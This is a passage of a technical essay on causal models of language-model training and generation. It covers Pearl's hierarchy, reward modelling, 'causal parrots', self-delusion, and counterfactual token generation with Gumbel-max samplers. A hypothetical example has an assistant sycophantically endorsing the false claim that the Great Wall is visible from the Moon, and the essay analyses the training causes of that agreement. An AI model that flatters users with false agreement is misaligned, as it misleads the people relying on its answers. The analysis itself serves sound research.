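# Causal models of how language models are trained and how they generate text

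## Structural causal models and how a language model is made

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its output depends on the prompt, the random numbers it draws while generating text, its numerical parameters, and the training data and reward signals that shaped those parameters. A causal model expresses these dependencies as equations. The equations give a claim such as "the training data caused this answer" an exact meaning, so we can ask what evidence would support it.

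Most of this work uses the structural causal model (SCM), a formalism that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in the mid-1990s. An SCM consists of a set of variables, an equation for each variable, called its mechanism, that gives its value from its direct causes, and a probability distribution over noise variables, which are inputs that nothing in the model explains. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines SCMs formally and also assumes that no variable is a direct or indirect cause of itself, so the noise values determine the values of all the other variables.

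The equations in an SCM have a direction, unlike those in ordinary algebra. In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl (2009) gives the example of a symptom whose severity equals some multiple of the severity of the disease plus noise. Solving this equation for the disease makes it look as if the symptom caused the disease. An SCM rules out that reading because the left side of each equation takes its value from the right side. Diagrams show this direction with arrows from cause to effect. An arrow means only that a direct influence is possible, while a missing arrow is the stronger claim that there is none.

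### One disease, one symptom, three questions

Let X be the severity of the disease and Y the severity of the symptom, with these mechanisms:

X = U

Y = 2X + W

U and W are noise variables, each either 0 or 1. Suppose both are 0 in 40% of patients, both are 1 in another 40%, and each of the two mixed cases occurs in 10%. U and W tend to agree because of something outside the model, such as old age, that causes the disease and also worsens the symptom through a separate mechanism.

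A doctor who observes that a patient is free of the disease (X = 0) knows that U is 0. W is 1 in a fifth of such patients, so the expected symptom is 0.2. The same reasoning gives 2.8 for patients with the disease.

Now suppose that a treatment removes the disease from everybody. Pearl writes this intervention as do(X = 0), which replaces the mechanism for X with the constant 0 and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The old patients are still old, so W is 1 for half of the population and the average symptom is 0.5. If the intervention instead gave everyone the disease, do(X = 1), the average would be 2.5. These two averages differ by 2, the coefficient of X in the equation, whereas the averages of the two observed groups differed by 2.6. The extra 0.6 comes from confounding, which means that a common influence affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, so they are associated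 for a reason other than the effect of one on the other.

The counterfactual question concerns one patient. She had the disease (X = 1) and a symptom of severity 2. How bad would her symptom have been without the disease? The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the noise from what happened. Since 2 = 2 × 1 + W, her W must be 0.
2. Change the variable. Replace the mechanism for X with X = 0.
3. Recompute, keeping her noise. Y = 2 × 0 + 0 = 0.

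She would have had no symptom. Another patient with the disease and a symptom of 3 must have W = 1, so without the disease she would still have had a symptom of 1. Neither 0 nor 1 matches the 0.2 that the doctor expects on seeing a healthy patient or the 0.5 that follows from curing everyone.

The literature calls the three steps abduction, action and prediction. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out that the same procedure answers simpler questions when a step is left out. It answers questions about interventions without abduction, and questions about observations without action. The procedure also depends on a choice to hold background conditions fixed. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes these conditions as the same in the actual and imagined cases, with a modified mechanism accounting for any difference between them. In the example, the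 imagined patient is the same age as the real one.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Pearl arranged these questions in three levels, which he associated with seeing, doing and imagining. The first level concerns P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x occurred. The second concerns P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if someone made x happen. The third concerns the probability that y would have occurred if x had happened, given that something else actually happened.

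Besides inflating an effect, confounding can reverse its apparent direction. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug helps the resistant patients and harms the others. Only resistant patients show a certain symptom, and doctors mostly prescribe the drug when they see it. In the records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who did not. But only 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% would survive if no one did. The drug looks effective in the records because doctors, by relying on the symptom, mostly gave it to patients who were going to do well.

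A randomised trial would expose the error, because a coin toss decides who gets the drug, regardless of the patient's resistance. But trials also have a limit, which Bareinboim and colleagues show with a second pair of imaginary models. In both, half of the patients receive a treatment at random and half of each group recovers. In model A, the treatment does nothing and a hidden coin decides who recovers. In model B, the coin still decides, but treatment reverses which side means recovery, so every patient who recovers with the treatment would have died without it, and every patient who dies with it would have recovered without it. No trial of any size can distinguish the two models, because their recovery rates are identical. Yet for a patient who had the treatment and died, the probability that she would have lived without it is 0 under model A and 1 under model B.

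The same authors prove that this is the normal situation. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem shows that, for almost every SCM, complete knowledge of one level leaves questions at the higher levels open. "Almost every" means that an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception. One exception is an SCM in which Y copies X with no noise of its own. Experiments then settle every counterfactual about Y, because there is no hidden noise to infer.

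So moving up a level requires assumptions. A quantity is identifiable when any two models that satisfy the stated assumptions and agree on the available evidence must also agree on the quantity. One strong set of assumptions is that the diagram is known, has no loops, and connects variables whose noise terms are all independent of each other. Pearl shows that observational data on all those variables then identify the effect of every intervention. But the data cannot establish that the noise terms are independent, so support for that assumption has to come from an experiment or from knowledge of how the system works.

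In medicine such knowledge is usually partial. A language model, by contrast, is software, so anyone who has its parameters can read the computation from the code and rerun it with one input changed. The training process is also software, but rerunning it is far more expensive.

### From raw text to an assistant

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, symbols or numbers. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes generation as a loop with two components. A neural network takes the prompt and the text so far as input and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The loop repeats until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end.

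A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose that at temperature 1 the network gives one token a probability of 0.8 and the only other candidate 0.2. At temperature 0.5, the same network output gives probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.06, and at temperature 2, about 0.67 and 0.33. As the temperature approaches zero, the most probable token is drawn almost every time. Many systems also restrict the draw to the most probable tokens, either a fixed number of them (top-k sampling) or just enough to reach a set total probability (top-p sampling).

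Chatzi and colleagues use a simple example to show how the randomness in sampling complicates causal questions. A model says its favourite colour is blue and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. A user can intervene on the text by replacing the first "blue" with "purple" and letting the model continue from there. The new continuation may well differ from the old one, but it may also differ if the user keeps "blue" and only reruns the sampler, because the second run uses fresh random numbers. A single rerun with changed text therefore mixes the effect of the change with the effect of the new random numbers.

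The probabilities come from the network's parameters, which in current models number in the billions or more. Training sets these parameters, usually in several stages, each starting with the parameters from the previous stage.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The training program shows the network passages from a very large corpus, has it predict each next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This objective rewards predicting the text whether or not it is true, so it also rewards reproducing false statements that appear often in the corpus, in the contexts where people tend to write them.

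A pretrained model continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on example conversations in which a person or another model has written a suitable reply. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the text now shows how an assistant should behave.

Writing ideal replies is slow, and people find it easier to say which of two replies they prefer. Developers therefore collect comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that gives each response a numerical score. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe the standard method, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the model says that a rater prefers y to an alternative y′ with probability

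σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean an even chance of winning the comparison. A lead of 1 point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

These records are observational data, so confounding is possible here too. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of a system whose users both write the prompts and rate the replies. Medical experts ask about niche topics, receive replies full of jargon, and also like detailed, technical replies. Their expertise then influences both which replies they see and which they prefer. A reward model fitted to such records could overestimate how much a lay reader would like the jargon.

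The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the model close to the reference model, the version this stage started from. For some tasks, an automatic check can supply the reward instead, such as running tests on a piece of code.

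### An assistant endorses a false claim

Suppose a user writes that he is certain the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon, and asks whether he is right. The assistant wrongly says that he is. Why did it give that answer?

The prompt is one possible cause of the reply, since the user said he was certain and a neutral question might have drawn a correction. Sampling is another, because if the network gave an affirmative opening a probability of 0.3, most runs on the same prompt would have gone differently. The parameters may also be a cause, if another model or an earlier version of this one would have corrected him. The parameters depend in turn on the reward signal and the training data. Raters may have favoured replies that agreed with them, in which case the reward model learned to score agreement highly and reinforcement learning made it more common. (Researchers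 call a tendency to tell users what they want to hear "sycophancy".) The training data may also have repeated the myth so often that the network learned to predict it.

Several of these candidates can be causes of the same answer, in the sense that changing any one of them alone would have produced a correction. The training data and the reward signal can affect the answer only through the parameters. The parameters and the prompt together set the probabilities, and the sampler draws the answer from them.

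Conversation logs would be poor evidence of how much the user's tone affected the assistant's agreement. People probably sound most certain about popular misconceptions, which are also the ones that the training data repeat. The assistant could then agree more often with confident users even if their confidence had no effect on it. This problem is easy to avoid here by giving the model the same claims in both a confident and a neutral wording, and running each version many times.

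Suppose the assistant agrees with the Great Wall claim in 30% of runs with the confident wording and in 10% with the neutral one. These rates are enough to calculate the average effect of changing the wording, but they give only a range for the probability that a neutral question would have prevented the error for a user who got the wrong answer. His run is among the 30% that ended in agreement. Between 0 and 10 of those 30 percentage points would also have ended in agreement under the neutral wording, so the probability is between two thirds and one. Further runs of the model will not narrow this range without an assumption about how the sampler turns random numbers into tokens.

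## Four meanings of "causal" in talk of language models

When we ask why the assistant endorsed the Great Wall myth, we are asking about the process by which a language model produces its text. People who write about causality and language models often mean something else by "causal". The word may refer to a rule about which tokens the network can use to make a prediction, to what a model has learned from its training text about causes and effects in the world, or to the process that led people to write that text. A finding about one of these four rarely answers a question about another.

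### The causal mask

Programmers call most text generators "causal language models" because they use a causal attention mask. Attention is the operation that combines information from different tokens. During training, the network processes a whole passage at once and predicts every token in it. This would be trivial if each prediction could draw on the token being predicted, so the mask blocks that token and every token after it.

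This use of "causal" comes from signal processing, where a causal filter uses only past inputs. It refers to the order of tokens, which need not match the order of causes and effects. In "the street is wet because it rained", the effect comes first, and the network predicts "rained" partly from "wet". The mask gives the network no information about rain or streets, but it does mean that a causal model of text generation has no arrow from a later token to an earlier one.

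### Causal knowledge absorbed from text

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Parrots* that a model trained only to predict text can pick up causal facts, because text can state them directly. For example, a scientist might infer from measurements in many places that altitude lowers temperature, while a language model can get the same fact from an encyclopedia article. This offers a way around the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which seems to imply that such a model can never learn what causes what, however much text it sees.

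They make this precise with a meta SCM, an SCM whose observational data contain the answers to questions about interventions in another SCM. Their example is the finding that countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, presumably because wealth increases both. Suppose a country is wealthy with probability 1/2, and each wealthy country has a 1/2 chance of high chocolate consumption and, independently, a 1/2 chance of many laureates. Other countries have neither. Half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate then have many laureates, but making every country eat a lot of chocolate would leave the overall share at a quarter. Nobody could work this out from records of chocolate and laureates alone, because the records would look the same if chocolate did produce laureates. The meta SCM is a second model with a single variable, whose value is the causal diagram of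 the first. Anyone who observes that variable learns that there is no arrow from chocolate to laureates. An article explaining the correlation gives a language model the same information.

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models get causal questions right only when the fact was in the training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce the training error. Such a model would be a "causal parrot". To prove the conjecture, someone would have to identify the meta SCM behind the causal statements in the training data, show that those statements minimise the training error, and show that models do repeat them. Zečević and colleagues consider the first two steps infeasible or extremely difficult, so they tested only what models answer. In one test they asked 20 questions of the form "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 45% correctly, Aleph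 Alpha's Luminous 50% and Meta's OPT 20%, although always answering yes would have scored 75%. GPT-4 answered all 20 correctly, but they suspected that its training data included their questions, which were already public. The three earlier models' failures are weak evidence for the conjecture, since a model that could reason, but only poorly, would also fail.

Better evidence of recitation comes from Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*. They tested whether models such as GPT-4 had memorised the causal diagrams commonly used as benchmarks. Given only a diagram's name and its variables, a model reproduced every arrow of three small, well-known diagrams but got no arrows right for four diagrams from more recent studies. A popular method of building diagrams from a language model's answers had an F1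 score of 0.93 on a famous diagram but only 0.54 on a recent one about Alzheimer's disease. (F1 combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found, and a perfect score is 1.) Some of that drop may instead be due to substantial disagreement among the experts behind the Alzheimer's diagram.

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) reports that models show no preference for original sentences over paraphrases, and treats this as evidence against verbatim memorisation. This finding does not rule out the parrot conjecture, since a model could recite a fact in any wording.

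The main reply to the conjecture is that a model trained passively need not lack causal ability. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) write in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational." Someone who only reads a report of a randomised trial still learns the results of an intervention. Text also contains many descriptions of people running experiments and explaining the results, so a model could learn how to experiment and then discover causal facts that nobody had written down.

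They tested this idea with a small neural network that learned by imitating an expert. In each episode, five variables, A to E, had a new set of causal links. The expert intervened on each variable in turn, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. D never influenced E during training. In the test episodes, D was often the best way to increase E, and the network still discovered and used the link, and earned close to the maximum reward. They also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, on a game in which the player experiments to find out whether colour, shape or texture determines the reward. The prompt contained four example games that covered only two of these properties. Chinchilla could solve games about the third, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

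These results are consistent with the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, because the learner gets its causal information from experiments. In the five-variable task, a network that could only observe the variables at test time failed. The causal structures were also small and had no loops. But the experiments show that passive training can produce more than a store of causal facts.

Newer models have also done well on problems with no familiar facts to rely on. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) used a benchmark in which a model is given the correlations and independences among unnamed variables and must judge whether a causal claim follows. Random guessing earns an F1 score of 20 out of 100, and GPT-4 had scored 29. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66, and 84 when the researchers split the problem into four prompts. Their prompts described the steps of a standard algorithm, so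 o3-mini was applying a method it had been given, which is a narrower skill than choosing the method.

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) went further by generating new SCMs and giving models a story, a table of data and programming tools. The correct response is to abstain when the story's causal diagram does not identify an effect. GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of the tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, and most other models passed between 67% and 81%. There were only about 34 such tasks, so small differences between models mean little. Memory of particular causal facts cannot explain Astra's score, because the SCMs were new, but it may have learned general methods from textbooks.

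None of this identifies the cause of any particular output. Whether a model recites or reasons, it produces text through some causal process, and we can ask how the output would change if the prompt were different. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish studying whether models can reason about causes from using causal methods to study the models.

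### The people behind the text

The people who wrote the training text knew things they did not write down. A waiter who writes "We have cheeseburgers today" has probably seen the menu, so a model that predicts his next sentence should treat this one as evidence about the menu. But suppose the model generates the same sentence by sampling, with no information about the menu. If it then treats the sentence as if a waiter had written it, it becomes confident, without evidence, that cheeseburgers are on the menu.

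Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. They illustrate it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model that learns from records of the expert will correctly predict a prize whenever the expert opens a box. If the model picks a box itself, its chance of a prize is only 1/2, but it will still predict a prize with certainty if it treats the choice as the expert's. In Pearl's notation, P(prize | box 1) is 1 but P(prize | do(box 1)) is 1/2, and the confounder is the prize's location.

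The other example, which allows for mistakes and bad luck, has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model learns to predict the expert's choices and the payouts from records that do not name the best machine. It then plays by sampling from its predictions.

Suppose the model chooses machine 3, which pays nothing. The odds that machine 3 was the best were initially 1 to 4. An expert is six times as likely to choose a machine if it is the best, so a model that treats its own choice as the expert's multiplies the odds by 6. It also divides them by 3, because the loss is a third as likely if the machine is the best. A model that treats its choice as an intervention only divides by 3.

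| | Own choice treated as the expert's | Own choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that machine 3 is best, before playing | 20% | 20% |
| After choosing it | 60% | 20% |
| After it pays nothing | 33% | 8% |
| Probability of choosing it again | 27% | 14% |

The deluded model gives machine 3 higher odds of being the best after losing on it than before playing. Each further choice of the machine multiplies the odds by 6 again, while a loss only divides them by 3, so the odds can rise toward certainty even if the machine keeps losing. Ortega and colleagues simulated three 20-round games for each way of treating the model's choices. When the model treated its choices as the expert's, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three games, and chose the same wrong machine 19 times in one of them. When it treated them as interventions, it ended up mostly choosing the best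 machine in all three.

The same calculation applies to a conversation. Let θ stand for whatever the human authors knew, and suppose the user writes x₁, the model writes x₂ and the user writes x₃. A model that treats all three as human text infers θ from

P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₂ | θ, x₁) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂).

The correct calculation omits the third factor, because the model wrote x₂ without access to θ. The calculation still uses x₃, the user's response to x₂, as evidence.

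To correct the error, Ortega and colleagues propose a different training signal for the model's own actions. The model still learns from outside text by predicting what actually appears, which they call factual teaching. When the model has to act, it predicts the expert's action, samples its own, and continues from there. The expert, who knows θ, reveals the action he would have taken, and training makes that action more probable. They call this counterfactual teaching. Since the model acts without knowing θ, its actions during training carry no information about θ, and it learns not to treat them as evidence.

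This requires an expert who can respond to whatever the model does. Records of an expert's games are not enough, however many there are. If the expert in a record chose machine 1 and the model chooses machine 3, the record does not show what would have happened next, and another record that begins with machine 3 may come from a game with a different best machine. Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of learning from records alone. In a chat, the model would also have to learn to treat the same token differently depending on who wrote it.

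Lampinen and colleagues reply that passive learning can sometimes succeed despite confounding, especially when the data contain explanations. The two results are compatible, because the expert in Lampinen's five-variable task learned the causal links from experiments that were also shown to the network, while the expert in Ortega's examples has knowledge that the records leave out. Ortega and colleagues note that the delusion disappears when there is no hidden confounder, and that it matters little when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. If a chat user pastes in the menu, most of the problem goes away. Reinforcement learning may also reduce it, because the model then trains on its own text. Lampinen and colleagues expect such training to produce more robust causal strategies, though they did not test this.

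The intervention do(x₂) in this argument belongs to a model of the world in which an informed person would have written x₂. A causal model of the text generator gives a different result, because the sampler uses fresh random numbers at each step. If a user deletes the model's last sentence and pastes the same words back, the probabilities of the next token do not change. Observing a past token and setting it by intervention therefore lead to the same predictions about what the generator will write next, even when they lead to different inferences about what is on the menu.

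### What a formal model of the generator needs

An analogy can suggest that a model's output has causes without specifying them. A formal causal model has to supply five things:

1. Named variables with definite possible values, such as the wording of a prompt or whether the answer is correct.
2. A mechanism for each variable. The network and sampler produce each token, and the training program produces the parameters.
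3. The noise, including the random numbers used in sampling and in training, and a statement of which noise terms are independent.
4. The permitted interventions, including what stays fixed when one variable changes.
5. A test of whether the available evidence and the assumptions identify the answer.

Developers can easily overlook the last item when they have a lot of data. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a language model that judges other models' responses and favours long ones. Without unbiased human ratings for comparison, developers cannot identify from the judge's scores how much a change to the system helps users, and collecting more scores only gives them a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

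The same five requirements apply when someone treats a reward model as an instrumental variable (a source of variation that affects an outcome only through the supposed cause) or names an internal component as the cause of a behaviour.

A claim in *Causality for Large Language Models* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) shows what the checklist adds. The survey covers both teaching models to reason about causes and removing bias from their outputs, and it attributes failures in both to a reliance on correlations. In one example, Meta's Llama 3 is given the sentence "The physician hired the secretary because he is highly recommended" and answers that "he" is the physician. The secretary is the more natural reading, since a recommendation is a reason to hire someone. According to the survey, the model links "he" to the physician because labour statistics associate "she" with secretaries more than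 with physicians.

Labour statistics can affect the answer only through the training text. The explanation therefore contains two claims: that the pronoun affects the answer, and that it does so because of how pronouns are paired with jobs in the training text.

The claim about the pronoun is easy to test. The variables are the pronoun, the two jobs, their order in the sentence and the person the model picks. The intervention replaces "he" with "she" and keeps everything else the same. As with the two wordings of the Great Wall question, each version needs many runs. Suppose the model picks the physician in 80% of runs with "he" and 75% with "she". The pronoun would then make little difference, and the model might tend to pick the subject of the sentence. Swapping the two jobs would help to check this. If the figures were 80% and 20%, the pronoun would make a large difference. Because the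 experimenter sets the prompt, these runs identify the average effect of the pronoun.

A model's answers to prompts do not identify the effect of its training text. The pairing of "she" with secretaries could have come from the pretraining corpus or from the smaller set of example conversations used in fine-tuning. Either source could produce a model that gives the same answers to every prompt, but removing the pairing from the pretraining corpus would change the answers only in the first case. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would need evidence about the training process, such as a model retrained on altered text.

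## Token generation as a structural causal model

With the parameters held fixed, text generation is simple enough to write out in full as an SCM. Chatzi and colleagues do this with three kinds of variable: the text so far, the probabilities that the network computes from it, and the token that the sampler draws. If Q is the prompt, and i counts the steps up to some maximum K, the mechanisms are:

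S₀ = Q

Dᵢ = f_D(Sᵢ₋₁)

Tᵢ = f_T(Dᵢ, Uᵢ)

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ followed by Tᵢ

Here f_D is the neural network, and Dᵢ is its list of probabilities for the tokens in the vocabulary. The sampler, f_T, turns those probabilities and random numbers Uᵢ into one token. Once it has drawn the end token, the remaining steps add nothing.

The noise variables are Q and U₁ to U_K, all independent of each other. The prompt, Q, counts as noise because the causal model doesn't include the user's reasons for typing it. A programmer can make the noise variables independent by giving each step new output from a good random number generator. The prompt and the random numbers together determine the whole text.

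### Rerunning an edited text

In the favourite-colour example, changing "blue" to "purple" and letting the model continue is an intervention on S₅, the text once it has five words (treating each word as one token). It does not give the counterfactual, because the sampler draws new values for U₆, U₇ and so on.

The counterfactual keeps the noise from the original run. The text before the edit stays the same, the edit replaces Sᵢ, and each later token is

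T′ⱼ = f_T(f_D(S′ⱼ₋₁), uⱼ),

where uⱼ is the noise that the sampler used at step j the first time. In Chatzi and colleagues' illustration, the model now adds that purple is the colour of lavender. The sentence has the same form as the original one about the sea, and any difference between them is due to the edit.

This is the procedure of abduction, action and prediction, except that abduction requires no inference if the program saved its random numbers. If nobody saved them, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives a way to infer possible noise values from the finished text.

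Reusing the random seed, the number that starts a random number generator, does not by itself give each token its original draw. The same seed always produces the same sequence of draws, and the original run used the first five to write "My favourite colour is blue" and the sixth to write the full stop. If the user pastes in the five edited words and restarts the generator with the same seed, the full stop gets the first draw, which originally produced "My". Every later token also gets a draw from five steps too early.

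A programmer could fix this by skipping five draws, but would still have to choose f_T. Many samplers draw tokens with exactly the right probabilities, but when those probabilities change, the same random number can produce different tokens in different samplers. The network's probabilities alone therefore don't identify the counterfactual.

### The Gumbel-max sampler

Chatzi and colleagues settle the matter by specifying the sampler. They use one that Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, had proposed as a causal model of outcomes such as a patient's response to treatment. For every token t in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a number rₜ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

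gₜ = −log(−log rₜ).

These values are called Gumbel noise. The sampler adds each one to its token's log probability to get log pₜ + gₜ, and returns the token with the largest sum.

To see why this gives every token the right probability, let eₜ = −log rₜ, which has an exponential distribution with rate 1, like the waiting time for an alarm that is equally likely to go off at any moment. Since log pₜ + gₜ = log(pₜ / eₜ), the token with the largest sum is the one with the smallest eₜ / pₜ, which is the waiting time for an alarm with rate pₜ. When several independent alarms are running, the chance that a particular one goes off first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The rates here sum to 1, so token t is chosen with probability pₜ.

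Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B, with noise values 0.2 and 0.5. The table shows what happens when the probabilities change and the noise stays the same.

| Probabilities of A and B | Sum for A | Sum for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | −0.51 + 0.2 = −0.31 | −0.92 + 0.5 = −0.42 | A |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | −0.36 + 0.2 = −0.16 | −1.20 + 0.5 = −0.70 | A |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.69 + 0.2 = −0.49 | −0.69 + 0.5 = −0.19 | B |

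B's noise is 0.3 higher than A's, so A is chosen only if it is more than e^0.3 (about 1.35) times as probable as B. A's probability must therefore be above about 0.57.

Suppose we know that the sampler drew A when the probabilities were 0.6 for A and 0.4 for the other token, but we don't know what the noise was. We can still calculate the probability that the same noise would have produced A at 0.5 and 0.5. Any noise that produces A at 0.5 also produces it at 0.6, so the probability is 0.5/0.6, or 5/6. A fresh draw would produce A only half the time. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that counterfactuals of this kind always make the observed token more probable.

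### Counterfactual stability

Oberst and Sontag chose Gumbel noise because it guarantees a property that they call counterfactual stability. Suppose the sampler drew token i, and the probabilities then change from p to p′. Stability means that token i can give way to another token j only if

p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ.

The probability of j must have risen by a larger factor than that of i, or fallen by a smaller one. If a change only makes the original token more probable relative to the others, the sampler should draw that token again.

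The proof for Gumbel noise is short. Token i won the first time, so gⱼ − gᵢ was at most log pᵢ − log pⱼ. For j to win the second time, the same difference must exceed log p′ᵢ − log p′ⱼ. Both can be true only if log p′ᵢ − log p′ⱼ is less than log pᵢ − log pⱼ, which rearranges to the condition above.

Cumulative sampling, another standard method, lacks this property. It places the tokens in a fixed order along a line from 0 to 1, gives each a stretch as long as its probability, draws a single number u, and selects the token whose stretch contains u. With probabilities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, the second token covers the stretch from 0.30 to 0.70, so u = 0.35 selects it. If the probabilities change to 0.36, 0.50 and 0.14, the first token's stretch extends to 0.36 and the same u selects the first token, even though the second token's probability rose by 25% and the first's by only 20%. A Gumbel-max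 sampler that had drawn the second token would draw it again with the same noise, whatever that noise was. Cumulative sampling would also select the second token again if that token came first in the order, so the counterfactuals of cumulative sampling depend on the arbitrary numbering of the vocabulary.

Oberst and Sontag give a more extreme example. Four outcomes have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, and the second one occurs. The counterfactual is what would have occurred if the probabilities had been 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. A cumulative sampler that lists the outcomes in that order always gives the third outcome, even though the third became less likely and the second's probability did not change. If the last two outcomes swap places in the order, the sampler always gives the fourth. The Gumbel-max sampler gives the second outcome again with probability 0.77 and the fourth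 with probability 0.23. No amount of data on outcomes can show which of the three samplers was used.

The figure of 0.77 depends on the noise distribution as well as on stability. Stability rules out a switch to the first or third outcome, but the noise distribution determines how often the second changes to the fourth. With only two possible outcomes, stability is enough to fix the answer. In the Great Wall example, reruns showed only that the probability that a neutral question would have prevented the error was between two thirds and one. If the assistant's verdict were a single draw between "yes" and "no", stability would make that probability exactly two thirds, because 10 of the 30 percentage points that gave "yes" would still give "yes" after a neutral question. A cumulative sampler that reversed the order of the two tokens for neutral questions would make it one. Real replies take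 many draws, and stability applies to each draw separately, so it gives no such simple answer for a whole reply.

It is debatable whether stability is the right requirement. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal's view that stability needs a separate justification for each application and can permit some counterfactuals it was meant to exclude. Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects that it biases the answers toward the original output. But an operator who builds the Gumbel-max sampler into a system doesn't have to assume anything about f_T, because the code defines it.

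In medicine there is no such code to read, and the probabilities are also uncertain. Oberst and Sontag tested their method on a simulation of sepsis treatment. They learned the probabilities from the records of 1,000 simulated patients, after removing the data on glucose and diabetes, and used them to derive a new treatment policy. Standard estimates rated this policy above the simulated doctors' policy, but it was actually worse. The counterfactuals were just as optimistic. In 10% of the cases, according to the model, a patient who had died would most likely have recovered under the new policy. One such patient had dangerously low glucose, and the new policy would have stopped the treatment. A language model does not have this problem because its network computes the exact probabilities that the sampler uses.

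### Saving and replaying the noise

The sampler needs a noise value for every token in the vocabulary at every step. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a reply of 1,000 tokens would use 100 million values. Chatzi and colleagues avoid storing them by saving the state of the random number generator at each step, so that the program can regenerate the values later. They say that each state takes 16 integers in the neural network library PyTorch, so the same reply needs only 16,000 integers. The memory needed grows with the length of the reply but doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary.

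The procedure for an edit at step i is then:

1. During the original run, save the generator's state before drawing each token.
2. Copy the original text up to the edit and make the change.
3. At each later step, run the network on the new text, restore the state saved for that step, and regenerate the Gumbel noise.
4. Add the noise to the new log-probabilities, append the token with the largest sum, and continue until that is the end token.

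This takes about as much computation as generating the text normally and requires no further training. But it requires control of the sampler, which someone who only sends prompts to a company's model does not have.

Temperature changes the probabilities before the noise is added, so the stability guarantee still holds. At a temperature of zero, the noise has no effect, and rerunning the model on the edited text gives the counterfactual directly.

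Top-k and top-p sampling are easy to include, because the sampler can pick the largest sum of log-probability and noise among the tokens that remain. But Chatzi and colleagues warn that stability may then fail. Suppose the sampler keeps only the two most probable tokens. A, B and C have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and noise of 0, 1 and 0. B beats A, by −0.20 to −0.69. An edit to the text then changes the probabilities to 0.40, 0.29 and 0.31, while the noise stays the same. B is now in third place and drops out, and A beats C. The chosen token has changed from B to A, even though A's probability fell by a fifth and B's by only a thirtieth. If the sampler had kept all three tokens, B would have won again.

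### How far the new text departs from the old

Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on two small models with publicly available parameters, Meta's Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Mistral's Ministral-8B-Instruct. In one example, Llama had written a story about Captain Lyra, who searches for a legendary island, finds treasure there, and ends up alone and full of regret. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest with the original noise. The next sentence was identical, but the stories soon diverged, and Maeve's ended with a kiss from her lost love.

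The name has no obvious bearing on the plot, but it slightly changes the network's probabilities at every later step. Eventually the network selects a different token, and from then on it is continuing a different text. The saved noise is also tied to step numbers rather than to places in the plot. If the new version takes one more token to say the same thing, the noise that helped to select "island" is applied one token too early. Some edits still made little difference. Deleting the word "trusty" from a description of the captain's ship changed only the last few words of the story.

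For a larger test, they took 2,000 questions from a collection of real conversations with chatbots and had each model answer briefly. They then made two separate edits to each answer, one in the first half and one in the second. Each edit replaced a random token with another that had a fairly high probability under the network at that point. After each edit, they generated the rest of the answer once with fresh noise and once with the original noise. They compared both versions with the original answer by edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another), adjusted for length.

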